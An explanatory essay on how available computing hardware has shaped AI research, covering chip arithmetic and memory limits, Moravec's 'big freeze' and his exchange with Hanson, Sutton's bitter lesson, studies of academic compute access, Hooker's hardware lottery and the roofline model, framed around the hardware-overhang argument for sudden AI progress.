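# How available hardware shapes AI design, and the hardware-overhang argument for sudden AI progress

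## Hardware, software and what an AI system needs from each

An artificial intelligence (AI) system combines software, the instructions and stored numbers that turn an input into an output, with hardware, the machines that carry out the instructions. Researchers can only test ideas that run in reasonable time on computers they can afford, so the available hardware influences which AI designs they try and which they keep. Hardware may also influence how abruptly AI improves. Nobody can say how much hardware a far more capable AI would need until its software is written, and manufacturers keep building hardware in the meantime. If the software comes late, the world may already have much more hardware than the software needs. Writers on AI call this a hardware overhang, and some argue that it would make the next stretch of progress sudden.

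### Processors, memory and links

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the outputs are good. Using the trained network consists almost entirely of multiplying numbers by parameters and adding the products.

The processor does this arithmetic. The memory holds the parameters, and its bandwidth (how much data it can deliver per second) limits how fast they reach the processor. When a network is too large for one chip, several chips must exchange partial results over the links between them. *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, by Nvidia's chief scientist (Dally, 2024), lists the company's B200 chip as performing 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) operations per second on 8-bit numbers, with 192 gigabytes of memory, a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second,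 and links that carry 1.8 terabytes per second.

At those rates, the processor could perform 1,250 operations in the time the memory takes to deliver one 8-bit parameter, which occupies one byte. A network answering a single user needs only two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a network of 1.6 trillion parameters running on twenty H100s, Nvidia's previous generation of chip. One pass through the network takes about 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic, but reading the parameters from memory takes about 27 milliseconds. The processors do useful work roughly 0.2% of the time, even before counting any delay on the links. Companies that run AI services avoid much of this waste by handling many users' requests together, so that the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for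 all the requests.

A count of operations per second can therefore mislead about what a stock of chips can do. The research institute Epoch AI has built an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while 8-bit computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. Designers can also change the balance between computing, memory and communication. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes chips from Groq and Cerebras that build the memory directly into the processor. Groq's chip moves data at 150 terabytes per second, well over ten times the B200's rate.

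Adding processors is a different matter from making each one faster. Work that splits into independent pieces speeds up with every processor added, whereas work in which each step needs the result of the step before does not. Most jobs mix the two, and a formula called Amdahl's law gives the gain. If a fraction *p* of a job's running time splits perfectly over *N* processors and the rest does not split at all, then

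speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*).

With *p* = 0.9, ten processors make the job 5.3 times as fast and a thousand make it 9.9 times as fast. No number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast, because the part that does not split still takes a tenth of the original time. The law assumes that the job stays the same size, but in AI it rarely does. Developers with a thousand processors usually train a bigger network on more data instead of training the old one in less time, and most of the extra work splits well across processors.

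Language models involve both kinds of work. During training, thousands of chips can process different stretches of text at the same time. A finished model, however, writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates how four constraints limit this process: arithmetic, memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of the network between chips, and latency (the delay before data start to arrive). Under these constraints, an operator who wants a single stream of tokens to run faster has to pay more per token. An operator with a thousand times as many chips can run a thousand times as many copies of a model, but can't make one copy write a thousand times as fast.

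### Units of computation

Engineers count AI work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a machine's speed. A person doing one operation a second would need more than 300 million years to do what a B200 can do in one second.

Writings from the 1990s mostly measure computing speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a single step that a processor executes, such as adding two whole numbers, fetching a number from memory, or jumping to another part of the program. A person carrying out one instruction per second would need about eleven and a half days to do what a 1-MIPS machine does in a second. There is no fixed conversion rate between MIPS and FLOP/s, because some instructions involve no arithmetic and a single instruction on a modern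 AI chip can trigger a whole block of multiplications. Comparisons between old forecasts in MIPS and new hardware in FLOP/s are therefore rough.

Training compute is the total computation used to produce a trained model. Epoch AI estimates it in two ways, one of which is to count operations. Running a token forward through a network takes about two FLOP per connection (roughly, per parameter). Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes twice as many FLOP as the forward pass, so the total is about six FLOP per parameter for each token. A network with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a network uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count.

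The other way is to start from the hardware. In Epoch AI's worked example, a developer used V100s, an older Nvidia chip, for 2,500 chip-days. Each chip is rated at 125 trillion FLOP/s, the training run used 30% of that, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Anyone who uses the ratings of the world's chips to estimate what AI they could support has to make a similar reduction for unused capacity.

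Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 language model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum a second without rest, they would need about two billion years to do that many. According to Epoch AI, the European Union's AI Act also uses FLOP, setting a threshold of 10²⁵ for identifying models that pose "systemic risks".

Running compute, or inference compute, is the computation per second that one copy of a finished system needs to operate. The 1.6-trillion-parameter network described above performs 3.2 trillion operations per token. At ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, one copy needs 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is a third of one percent of a B200's rating, but the network needs at least nine B200s because its parameters fill 1.6 terabytes and each chip holds 192 gigabytes. An AI chip at full load draws about as much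 power as a countertop microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so nine chips at full load would draw about as much as nine microwaves. Nearly all of the chips' arithmetic capacity would remain free for other users.

### Effective compute

Better software can take the place of some hardware. A task of 10²⁰ operations takes about 28 hours on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. A machine twice as fast would cut the time to 14 hours, and so would an algorithm that needs half as many operations. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, notes more generally that performance gets faster with either a more efficient algorithm on fixed hardware or faster hardware running a fixed algorithm. He also cites a 2013 study by Katja Grace, which found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to performance as better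 hardware had across several fields of computing.

Because the two gains multiply, researchers combine them in one quantity:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × physical compute.

Algorithmic efficiency is measured relative to a reference design. A developer who uses 10²⁴ FLOP on a design that needs half the operations of the reference has 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute, the amount the reference would have needed for the same result. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a tool for forecasting when AI might transform the economy, derives physical FLOP from spending and hardware prices, then adjusts for algorithmic progress to get effective FLOP.

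Only one of the formula's two factors is easy to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates, ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, of how fast software reduces the training compute needed for a given ability. The essay also points out that the formula treats a software improvement as equally valuable at every scale, even though some improvements save little on a small training run and a great deal on a large one.

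Software can also reduce the computation needed to train a model by using the results of earlier computation. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute. But its developers trained it on BERT's outputs, so BERT had to exist first. In some cases, software and hardware are complements. Brundage gives the example of DistBelief, a Google system that let researchers spread the training of one network over a large cluster of machines. Before such software existed, a bigger cluster was of little use for training a single network. He adds that faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms sooner.

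### How hardware grows

AI developers get more hardware as computation becomes cheaper, as they spend more on it, and as chip designers tailor chips more closely to AI.

The fall in the price of computation has the longest history. From the 1960s to the 2010s, engineers doubled the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip roughly every two years, a pattern known as Moore's Law. *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that the pattern is slowing because each further reduction in transistor size takes more engineering than the last. Computation has still become cheaper. Nvidia's leading chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that the later chip performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the improvement since 2023 at 49% a year.

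Spending has contributed more. The same dashboard shows the training compute of leading language models growing fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training growing 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, which is close to the fivefold growth, so spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale, although the periods do not match exactly. A separate Epoch AI breakdown, reported in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, attributes about 40% of the growth to larger numbers of chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer training runs. A longer run needs no new hardware, so training compute can rise for a while even when the stock of chips does not.

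Designing chips for specific tasks has produced the most striking gains per chip. A general-purpose processor (CPU) mostly executes instructions in sequence. AI chips, many descended from graphics processors (GPUs), perform huge numbers of identical, independent calculations in parallel, at lower numerical precision. CSET estimated that they were tens to thousands of times as fast and efficient as CPUs for AI work, and that a thousandfold advantage equals 26 years of CPU progress under Moore's Law.

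Dally's slides break down a gain of about 5,000-fold over twelve years in the speed at which a single Nvidia chip runs neural networks. Simpler number formats contributed up to 32-fold, instructions that perform many multiplications at once 12.5-fold, and methods for skipping zeros twofold. These changes, which all suit the chip to neural networks, multiply to 800-fold. Smaller transistors and larger chips account for the remaining factor of six. The figures are Nvidia's own, and they count an operation on 4-bit numbers as equal to one on 32-bit numbers, which inflates the total. Epoch AI thinks developers have already taken most of the easy gains from lower precision, since common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and can hardly shrink further.

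Unlike a cheaper general-purpose computer, which helps every program, a specialised chip helps only programs that do its kind of arithmetic. A future AI design built on long chains of dependent steps would gain little from the 800-fold improvement. Ideas that happen to suit the machines of their day have an advantage, which the researcher Sara Hooker named the hardware lottery.

### The argument in outline

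The hardware-overhang argument makes four claims. First, available hardware influences which AI designs researchers develop. Second, nobody knows the hardware requirement of a more advanced design (the least hardware on which it reaches a given ability) until the design exists. Third, the world's hardware can therefore grow far beyond that requirement while the software is missing. Fourth, once somebody finds the software, its owners can use the surplus immediately, and AI ability jumps. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) explains the jump by arguing that if the first roughly human-like software reaches human level on a small amount of hardware, scaling it up at once might produce something substantially superhuman. According to the same page, nobody knows how the performance of such software would respond to extra hardware. The argument also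 contains a tension, because researchers who favour designs that use all the computing power they can get will tend to leave little spare.

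## How the amount of computing power decides which AI designs are tried

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, claimed in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI programs improve about as fast as AI researchers get access to faster computers. Computers had become enormously faster since 1960, yet AI had achieved little in that time, which seemed to contradict his claim. Moravec argued that AI researchers had received almost none of the extra speed.

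### The big freeze

By Moravec's figures, general computing power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a single AI program stayed close to 1 MIPS. He called these thirty years "the big freeze".

In the 1950s the few AI laboratories had the largest computers of the day, running at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. The first reasoning and translation programs disappointed their funders, who then paid only for medium-sized machines. For almost all of the 1970s, researchers worked on PDP-10 computers that ran at just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s many groups bought Vax computers, which also ran at 1 MIPS but cost only $100,000. A workstation of the same speed cost about $10,000 by the middle of the decade, and a personal computer $1,000 by 1990. As computing became cheaper, the field bought more machines for more people, and no single program ran much faster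 than before.

Lack of money was the main cause, but beliefs about what AI needed also played a part. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI. McCarthy joked that the field lacked "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". He thought AI was software-limited, meaning that researchers didn't know how to program it, while Moravec thought it was hardware-limited.

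The freeze ended around 1990. The computing power available to an AI program reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998, and a later version of Moravec's chart, *AI's Sudden Boil*, shows 1,000 MIPS in 2000. Power doubled every year over the decade. Robots that could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s were soon driving across the country. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. The same run would have taken nearly five years on a 1-MIPS machine, and few researchers would have started it. Programs that find objects in a cluttered scene took about an hour per scene at 10 MIPS, and Moravec thought research careers were too short for much more elaborate experiments.

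Computer chess was an exception to the freeze in computing power. Because the game brought publicity, companies such as IBM, Cray and AT&T lent chess programmers their best machines from 1960 onwards. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, thousands of times the computing power other AI programs had. Chess programs had improved steadily over forty years, from a beginner's rating to a champion's. Moravec attributes this to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

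Chess is the closest thing in this history to a control group, because its programmers worked in the same decades as everyone else but had far more hardware. However, it is only one game, and an unusually favourable one, since faster hardware lets a chess program look further ahead and play better without any new idea. A program that translates Russian doesn't benefit in the same way. The evidence from the 1990s is hard to interpret because faster computers arrived together with more data and better algorithms, and Moravec did not try to separate their effects. The freeze also ended less sharply than his chart suggests, since he writes elsewhere in the same paper that widely available computers had reached 10 MIPS by the end of the 1980s.

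### Hand-crafted programs and learning programs

Moravec also claimed that the amount of computing power affects which kind of program works best. At 1 MIPS, he wrote, the best results come from programs carefully written by hand to get the most from every instruction. At 100 MIPS, a program can compare its input with a wide range of hypotheses. Such a program has so many adjustable parameters that a learning procedure sets them better than a programmer can.

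Programs that read printed text came to rely more on learning as computers got faster. The first good ones appeared in the late 1980s, on computers of about 10 MIPS. Programmers had built their detectors for parts of letters by hand, and the programs did very little learning. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything from examples. Speech recognition developed in a similar way. In 1992 a Carnegie Mellon group demonstrated Sphinx II, which understood continuous speech from any English speaker, with a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special signal-processing circuits, and it had learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recorded speech.

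If Moravec is right, a researcher who compared the two kinds of program on a 1-MIPS machine would have found the hand-written one better and dropped the other. The test would have been fair, but its result would have been correct only for that machine. A field can therefore abandon a design because of the hardware available, without anyone showing that the design is bad.

The threshold must depend on the task, however. Moravec mentions Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which ran on an IBM 704 in 1958 and beat a Connecticut state champion. The program learned the parameters it used to score positions. A computer slower than 1 MIPS was enough for this because checkers is a small problem. Reading and listening needed more parameters and many more examples, so learning in those fields had to wait for faster computers.

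### Hanson's objections

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked which researchers' computers determine the pace of AI progress. If progress depends on the median researcher's machine, funders could speed it up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depends on the best machine that any researcher has, the freeze at 1 MIPS proves little, because some AI researchers had access to much faster machines before 1990.

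Moravec replied that the faster machines were hardly usable. AI projects could not afford real supercomputers, and the specialised Connection Machine ran his robot program at only about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop computer. He accepted that concentrating resources would have helped in principle. Giving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would have multiplied the computing power of each remaining site by 100, which he counted as a lead of about seven years. But he expected the political reaction to cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that a tenth of the funding spread over a hundredth of the researchers would still give each of them ten times as much, which is a lead of more than three years at one doubling a year.

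Hanson's other objection was to Moravec's choice of examples, which came from chess, image analysis, and the recognition of speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they considered them limited by processor speed, and had chosen fields they considered limited by knowledge, meaning how many facts a program contained. Progress in fields that people picked out as compute-limited will naturally follow computing power, so it is little evidence of whether progress in the rest of AI would do the same.

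Moravec answered that those researchers had misjudged their own fields. He said they had tried to copy the conscious surface of human thought, when most of human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster computers would speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec conceded only that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, such as 100 trillion operations per second "dumped on a few researchers overnight". He still thought that computing power set the pace of progress under the conditions of 1998.

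Later language models have partly settled the question about knowledge in Moravec's favour. They absorb facts by training on trillions of words, so computing power has become a means of acquiring knowledge. This works only because people had already written the knowledge down. Moravec's concession about extreme cases also matters for the overhang argument, because it implies that a sudden surplus of hardware would not by itself produce the software to use it.

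### Firing researchers to buy computers

A few days later Moravec turned his view into a small model. He assumed a field of 1,000 researchers, each with one computer. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a baseline computer with support, so the field costs $200 million a year. The baseline computer starts at 100 MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. Full human-level AI needs 10⁸ MIPS, a figure Moravec took from his estimate of the brain's computing power.

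The baseline computer has to become a million times as fast, and a million is just under twenty doublings. AI therefore arrives in year 20. If the survivors of a round of firings each have *m* times the baseline computing power, then

years until AI = log₂(1,000,000 / *m*).

Moravec considered keeping 500, 125 or 10 researchers, and gave the arrival dates as years 19, 17 and 14, respectively. He divided the original $100 million computer budget among the remaining researchers and ignored the salaries saved by firing the others. The table adds the exact values, the results if those salaries were also spent on computers, and the total human work each plan allows.

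| Researchers kept | Computing per researcher | Moravec's year | Exact value | Computing if saved salaries also buy computers | Exact value then | Researcher-years of work by Moravec's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 20 | 19.9 | 1× | 19.9 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2× | 19 | 18.9 | 3× | 18.3 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8× | 17 | 16.9 | 15× | 16.0 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100× | 14 | 13.3 | 199× | 12.3 | 140 |

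Moravec's dates are right if he rounded up. He assigns the 100-MIPS computer to year 1, which moves every date one year later but leaves the differences between them unchanged. Leaving out salaries makes little difference. They are half of the original budget, so adding them can at most double the computing power per researcher, which changes the dates by at most one year.

The last column matters more, because it shows that the plan with ten researchers brings AI forward by six years but leaves less than a hundredth of the human work. The formula includes only hardware, so it gives the date when computers are fast enough, which is the date of AI only if the researchers have finished by then. Moravec acknowledged this. He did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error, because many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He also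 noted that an AI costing $10 million a year would have few uses in year 14, and that most people would have to wait several more years for an affordable one. A baseline computer reaches 10⁸ MIPS in year 20 under every plan, because the firings do not change the price of computing.

Hanson replied that the model needed a production function, which economists use to calculate output from the amount of each input. The output would be successful trials per year, and the inputs would be the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. One could then calculate the best research plan from this function, the number of trials that AI requires, and a forecast of hardware prices.

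He added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Suppose, for example, that the number of trials per year equals the number of researchers multiplied by the speed of each machine, and that this speed doubles every year. With a constant staff and budget, the twentieth year would yield more trials than the first nineteen combined, so money spent in the early years would add very little to the total.

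The conclusion fails if trials build on one another. If a researcher needs last year's result to design this year's experiment, a million researchers starting at once cannot finish the work sooner, just as a thousand processors cannot speed up a chain of dependent steps. Neither man estimated how much AI research is like this. The answer is important to the overhang argument because Hanson's plan would create an overhang on purpose, and the outcome would then depend on how quickly a large new workforce could write the software.

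Another commentator, David Villa, asked why nobody spent tens of millions of dollars on a computer for AI. Moravec answered that spending more increases computing power only linearly, while waiting increases it exponentially, so he was happy to wait. That was a reasonable view of AI budgets in 1998, but the leading developers of the 2020s have increased their spending on training exponentially.

### The bitter lesson

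Twenty-one years after Moravec's paper, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) drew on the same history to argue that general methods that use more computation have eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge of the task, and by a large margin. Its author, Rich Sutton, is a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward).

Sutton's explanation is that a research project lasts only a few years, during which the available computing power changes little, so the obvious way to get better results is to add human knowledge, such as the strategic principles of chess or the anatomy of the vocal tract. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows less than threefold in a three-year project but about a thousandfold in twenty years. Methods that can use the thousandfold increase then overtake those that can't. Sutton names two kinds of method that keep improving with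 more computation: search, which examines many possible courses of action, and learning from data or from self-play.

Sutton gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat Kasparov relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods that did much more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words and sounds. Neural networks later used even more computation and less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other shapes chosen by people. Sutton concludes that building in knowledge always helps at first, but progress then levels off. The knowledge also tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale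 up.

Sutton and Moravec describe the same pattern but judge the researchers differently. Moravec considers writing programs by hand the right choice when computers ran at 1 MIPS. Sutton calls the attempts to program human ways of thinking a colossal waste of time, although he grants that they worked better in the short run. If Moravec's account of character recognition is right, a researcher in that field who followed Sutton's advice in 1975 would have waited until the 1990s for computers fast enough to make learning worthwhile.

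In all of Sutton's cases, computation wins. Wlodzislaw Duch, another contributor to *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, had already mentioned a case where it did not, the Fifth Generation project of the 1980s. The project promoted its machines by how many logical inferences they could perform per second, but this kind of calculation turned out not to produce much intelligence, and little came of the project. When the economist Brad DeLong reposted Sutton's essay, he accepted that computation plus general methods keeps winning, but asked for what range of problems this holds (DeLong, 2025).

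The roboticist Rodney Brooks published the most substantial reply, *A Better Lesson* (2019), within a week. He argued that successful systems still contained human knowledge, but in different parts. For example, the networks that label images are convolutional, so their design builds in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this from examples would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose each network's structure and training procedure, and they encode what they want it to learn in the labels of huge data sets. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to ignore this work, and wanted researchers to compare all the resources each solution uses, including human effort and energy.

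Sutton had already listed convolution among the few notions that modern vision networks still use, so he and Brooks disagree less about what the networks contain than about how much it should count. Sutton's comparison still holds, since these networks contain much less knowledge of particular objects than the programs they replaced. But Brooks's example shows that computing power alone does not determine a design. Somebody had to think of convolution, which let computers do a task they could not otherwise have managed. The overhang argument depends on ideas of this kind, which suddenly reduce the hardware requirement by a large factor.

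Brooks also predicted that Sutton's approach would run short of hardware, because some computer architects reported that the doubling time for computing power on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. So far that has not happened, because specialised chips have continued to make computation cheaper and developers have bought far more of them. His remark that the largest training runs were already beyond individuals and even large university departments has held up much better.

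### What researchers with few chips study

Since about 2020, several groups have measured how unequal access to computing affects research. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and the fifty top-ranked universities had increased their share of AI research since 2012, when neural networks began their rapid rise. The paper called the gap between these institutions and the rest the "compute divide".

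The divide between academia and industry is widest for the largest models. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most computation for their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters that appeared in 2022, 16 came from companies alone and one came from universities alone.

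Academics who lack the hardware to train such models often study the ones that companies release. Google published BERT in 2018, and the number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that a free model of this kind can become a standard before competing designs have developed. If so, researchers adopt a company's design without ever having had the means to compare it with others. Models that companies offer only as a paid online service restrict research further. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, points out that researchers who use such a service have no access to the model itself.

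In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked 50 academics at 35 institutions what hardware they could use. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for some days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computers. Only 17% did any pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, and only on models with fewer than a billion parameters. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at three out of five or lower, and most wanted to run more expensive experiments. The sample was small, and respondents were recruited through social media and personal contacts.

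According to Khandelwal and colleagues, academic groups often give up controlled experiments that involve pre-training. As an example of the consequences, they cite CLIP, a 2021 model that connects images with text. Researchers credited its success largely to its training objective, which rewards the network for matching each picture with its own caption. Only three years later did controlled experiments show that the objective contributed less than researchers had thought. In the meantime, the field had built on CLIP's design without properly testing the alternatives.

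The same group found that better software expands what academics can try. The developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. On four A100s, an Nvidia chip common in universities, training would take 41 days with standard settings but 18 days with well-chosen ones. The shorter time puts it within reach of the better-equipped respondents.

Published papers show a similar pattern. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,900 accepted papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs. Studies of pre-training used significantly more GPUs than studies of later stages, and only 13% of papers dealt with pre-training. Hardware mostly did not differ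 significantly between subject areas or between methods. This is what one would expect if researchers choose questions that fit about four GPUs, although the data can't show how many would have chosen differently with more hardware.

Two studies of natural-language processing, the field that deals with human language, find that researchers' resources differ by topic. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted the hardware reported in 13,921 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Papers on language modelling, code and AI agents reported the most powerful hardware, while papers on syntax, sentiment and the structure of discourse generally reported less. Liang and Yu, in *Tracing Research Inequality in NLP*, found that teams from poorly funded institutions wrote more of the papers on declining topics, and teams from rich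 institutions more of those on growing ones. Their evidence on funding is weak, however, because they predicted each institution's resources, largely from how many papers and citations it had, and the predictions explained only 41% of the variation in known research spending.

More hardware doesn't guarantee a more influential paper. Chen and colleagues found that, among papers that reported their hardware, the best-equipped fifth had 84–90% of the total computing capability but received only 27–32% of the citations. After adjusting for topic, year and team size, ten times the capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank. Only 38.5% of the papers gave enough detail for a full calculation, and the measure covers the machine's size, not how long it ran. The adjusted result also compares papers on the same topic, so it can't show how hardware affects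 which topics people choose.

*Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, found that they worried more about shortages of talent and data than of computing power. Academics and industry researchers gave mostly similar answers. This is evidence against the claim that most researchers feel held back by hardware, but hardware may still have influenced what they work on. Hanson's point about how researchers choose their fields suggests one way to reconcile the survey with the other findings. A researcher who gave up compute-hungry questions years ago may have enough computing power for the questions that remain, and will truthfully report no shortage.

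Hanson's question about the median and the best-equipped researcher has become more pressing since 1998. In Chen and colleagues' data, the speed of the median paper's hardware rose about 14-fold in five years, from 91 trillion FLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which is about the combined rating of four A100s. The training compute of leading language models grew about fivefold a year, or roughly 3,000-fold over five years. Longer training runs explain part of the difference, but far from all of it. Four A100s running for a month at 30% of their rated speed perform about 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/500,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4.

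A gap that large can provide the surplus hardware that the overhang argument requires. Many academics test new methods on their own laboratory's machines before moving to larger clusters, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) notes that academics working under tight limits have often developed ideas that later scaled up. A design that succeeds on four GPUs could run almost immediately on hundreds of thousands of times as much computing power in existing data centres. An idea whose benefit appears only at large scale would fail the small test, and only the few developers with the largest clusters could find it.

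## How the kind of hardware favours some AI designs over others

An idea can fail because it needs a kind of calculation that GPUs do badly. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. By her figures, a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so most researchers work with the hardware that already exists.

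### From ordinary processors to graphics cards

Hooker's main example is the neural network. In her account, backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust each parameter, dates from 1963 and was reinvented in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks appeared in 1982, and a group trained one with backpropagation in 1989. Yet most of the field did not accept deep networks (those with many layers) as a promising direction until about three decades after these methods were available.

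She attributes most of the delay to CPUs. A neural network's arithmetic consists mainly of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. The many multiplications don't depend on one another, so they can be done at the same time. A CPU of the time could do only a few at once, and fetching the numbers used up the capacity of the single narrow channel between the CPU and its memory.

A series of essays in the early 1980s argued that neural networks would need massive parallelism, and several groups built special machines over the next fifteen years. Each machine had few users, little shared software and no consumer market to fund the next version. CPUs also became about a thousand times as fast between 1980 and 2010, so any lead a special machine had soon disappeared. Moravec told Hanson that robotics groups had the same problem with the special computers they built for vision, which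 took about five years to become usable. By then, ordinary computers offered the same power for less money.

The hardware that finally suited neural networks, the GPU, was developed for video games. Drawing a scene means doing the same simple calculation for many points, and the matrix multiplication used in neural networks has the same form. Several groups ran neural networks on GPUs between 2004 and 2010. Hooker illustrates the gain with two experiments. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with four GPUs and two CPU cores.

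The best-known result of the change was AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered in the 2012 ImageNet competition for labelling photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses left out the correct label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The network had 60 million parameters in eight layers, and training it on 1.2 million labelled photographs took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards.

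Each card had three gigabytes of memory, too little for the network its developers wanted to train. They put half of each layer's units on each card and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. Units in the third layer received signals from both halves of the second, while units in the fourth received signals only from the half of the third on the same card. The developers chose this pattern to keep traffic between the cards low enough, not because any theory of vision called for it. The split did little harm, since the two-card network still made fewer errors than a one-card version with half as many units in its convolutional layers. The developers said that memory and the training time they would tolerate limited the network's size, and they expected faster GPUs and larger data sets alone to improve the results.

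The history supports Hooker, but better-suited hardware was not the only change. The GPUs of 2012 suited neural networks better than CPUs did, but they could also do far more arithmetic than any computer researchers could afford in 1989, the cause Moravec stressed. The labelled photographs were also new. CSET's comparison, which equates a thousandfold advantage for AI chips with 26 years of CPU progress, gives a rough idea of how much the fit alone could matter. At that rate, a tenfold advantage equals about nine years of CPU progress. A poor fit therefore delays an idea until general-purpose machines catch up, and the world's stock of hardware keeps growing in the meantime.

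Programming languages added to the delay. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP or Prolog, which handle logical expressions well but are clumsy for neural networks. Hooker thinks this helped symbolic AI (programs that apply rules to stored facts) stay dominant for so long. But the failure of the Fifth Generation project showed that suitable tools were not enough to make symbolic AI succeed.

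### The roofline rule

A simple formula explains how a design that needs less arithmetic can still run more slowly. Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, a 2008 paper on processor performance, start from the fact that a chip has to fetch numbers before it can calculate with them:

speed reached = the lesser of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte).

Operations per byte is the number of calculations a program does for each byte it brings in from main memory. If the program does few, its arithmetic units wait for data, but if it does many, the speed of those units limits the program. On a graph of speed against operations per byte, the two limits form a slope followed by a flat line, like the outline of a roof. They meet at the ridge point, the lowest number of operations per byte at which a program can reach the chip's peak speed.

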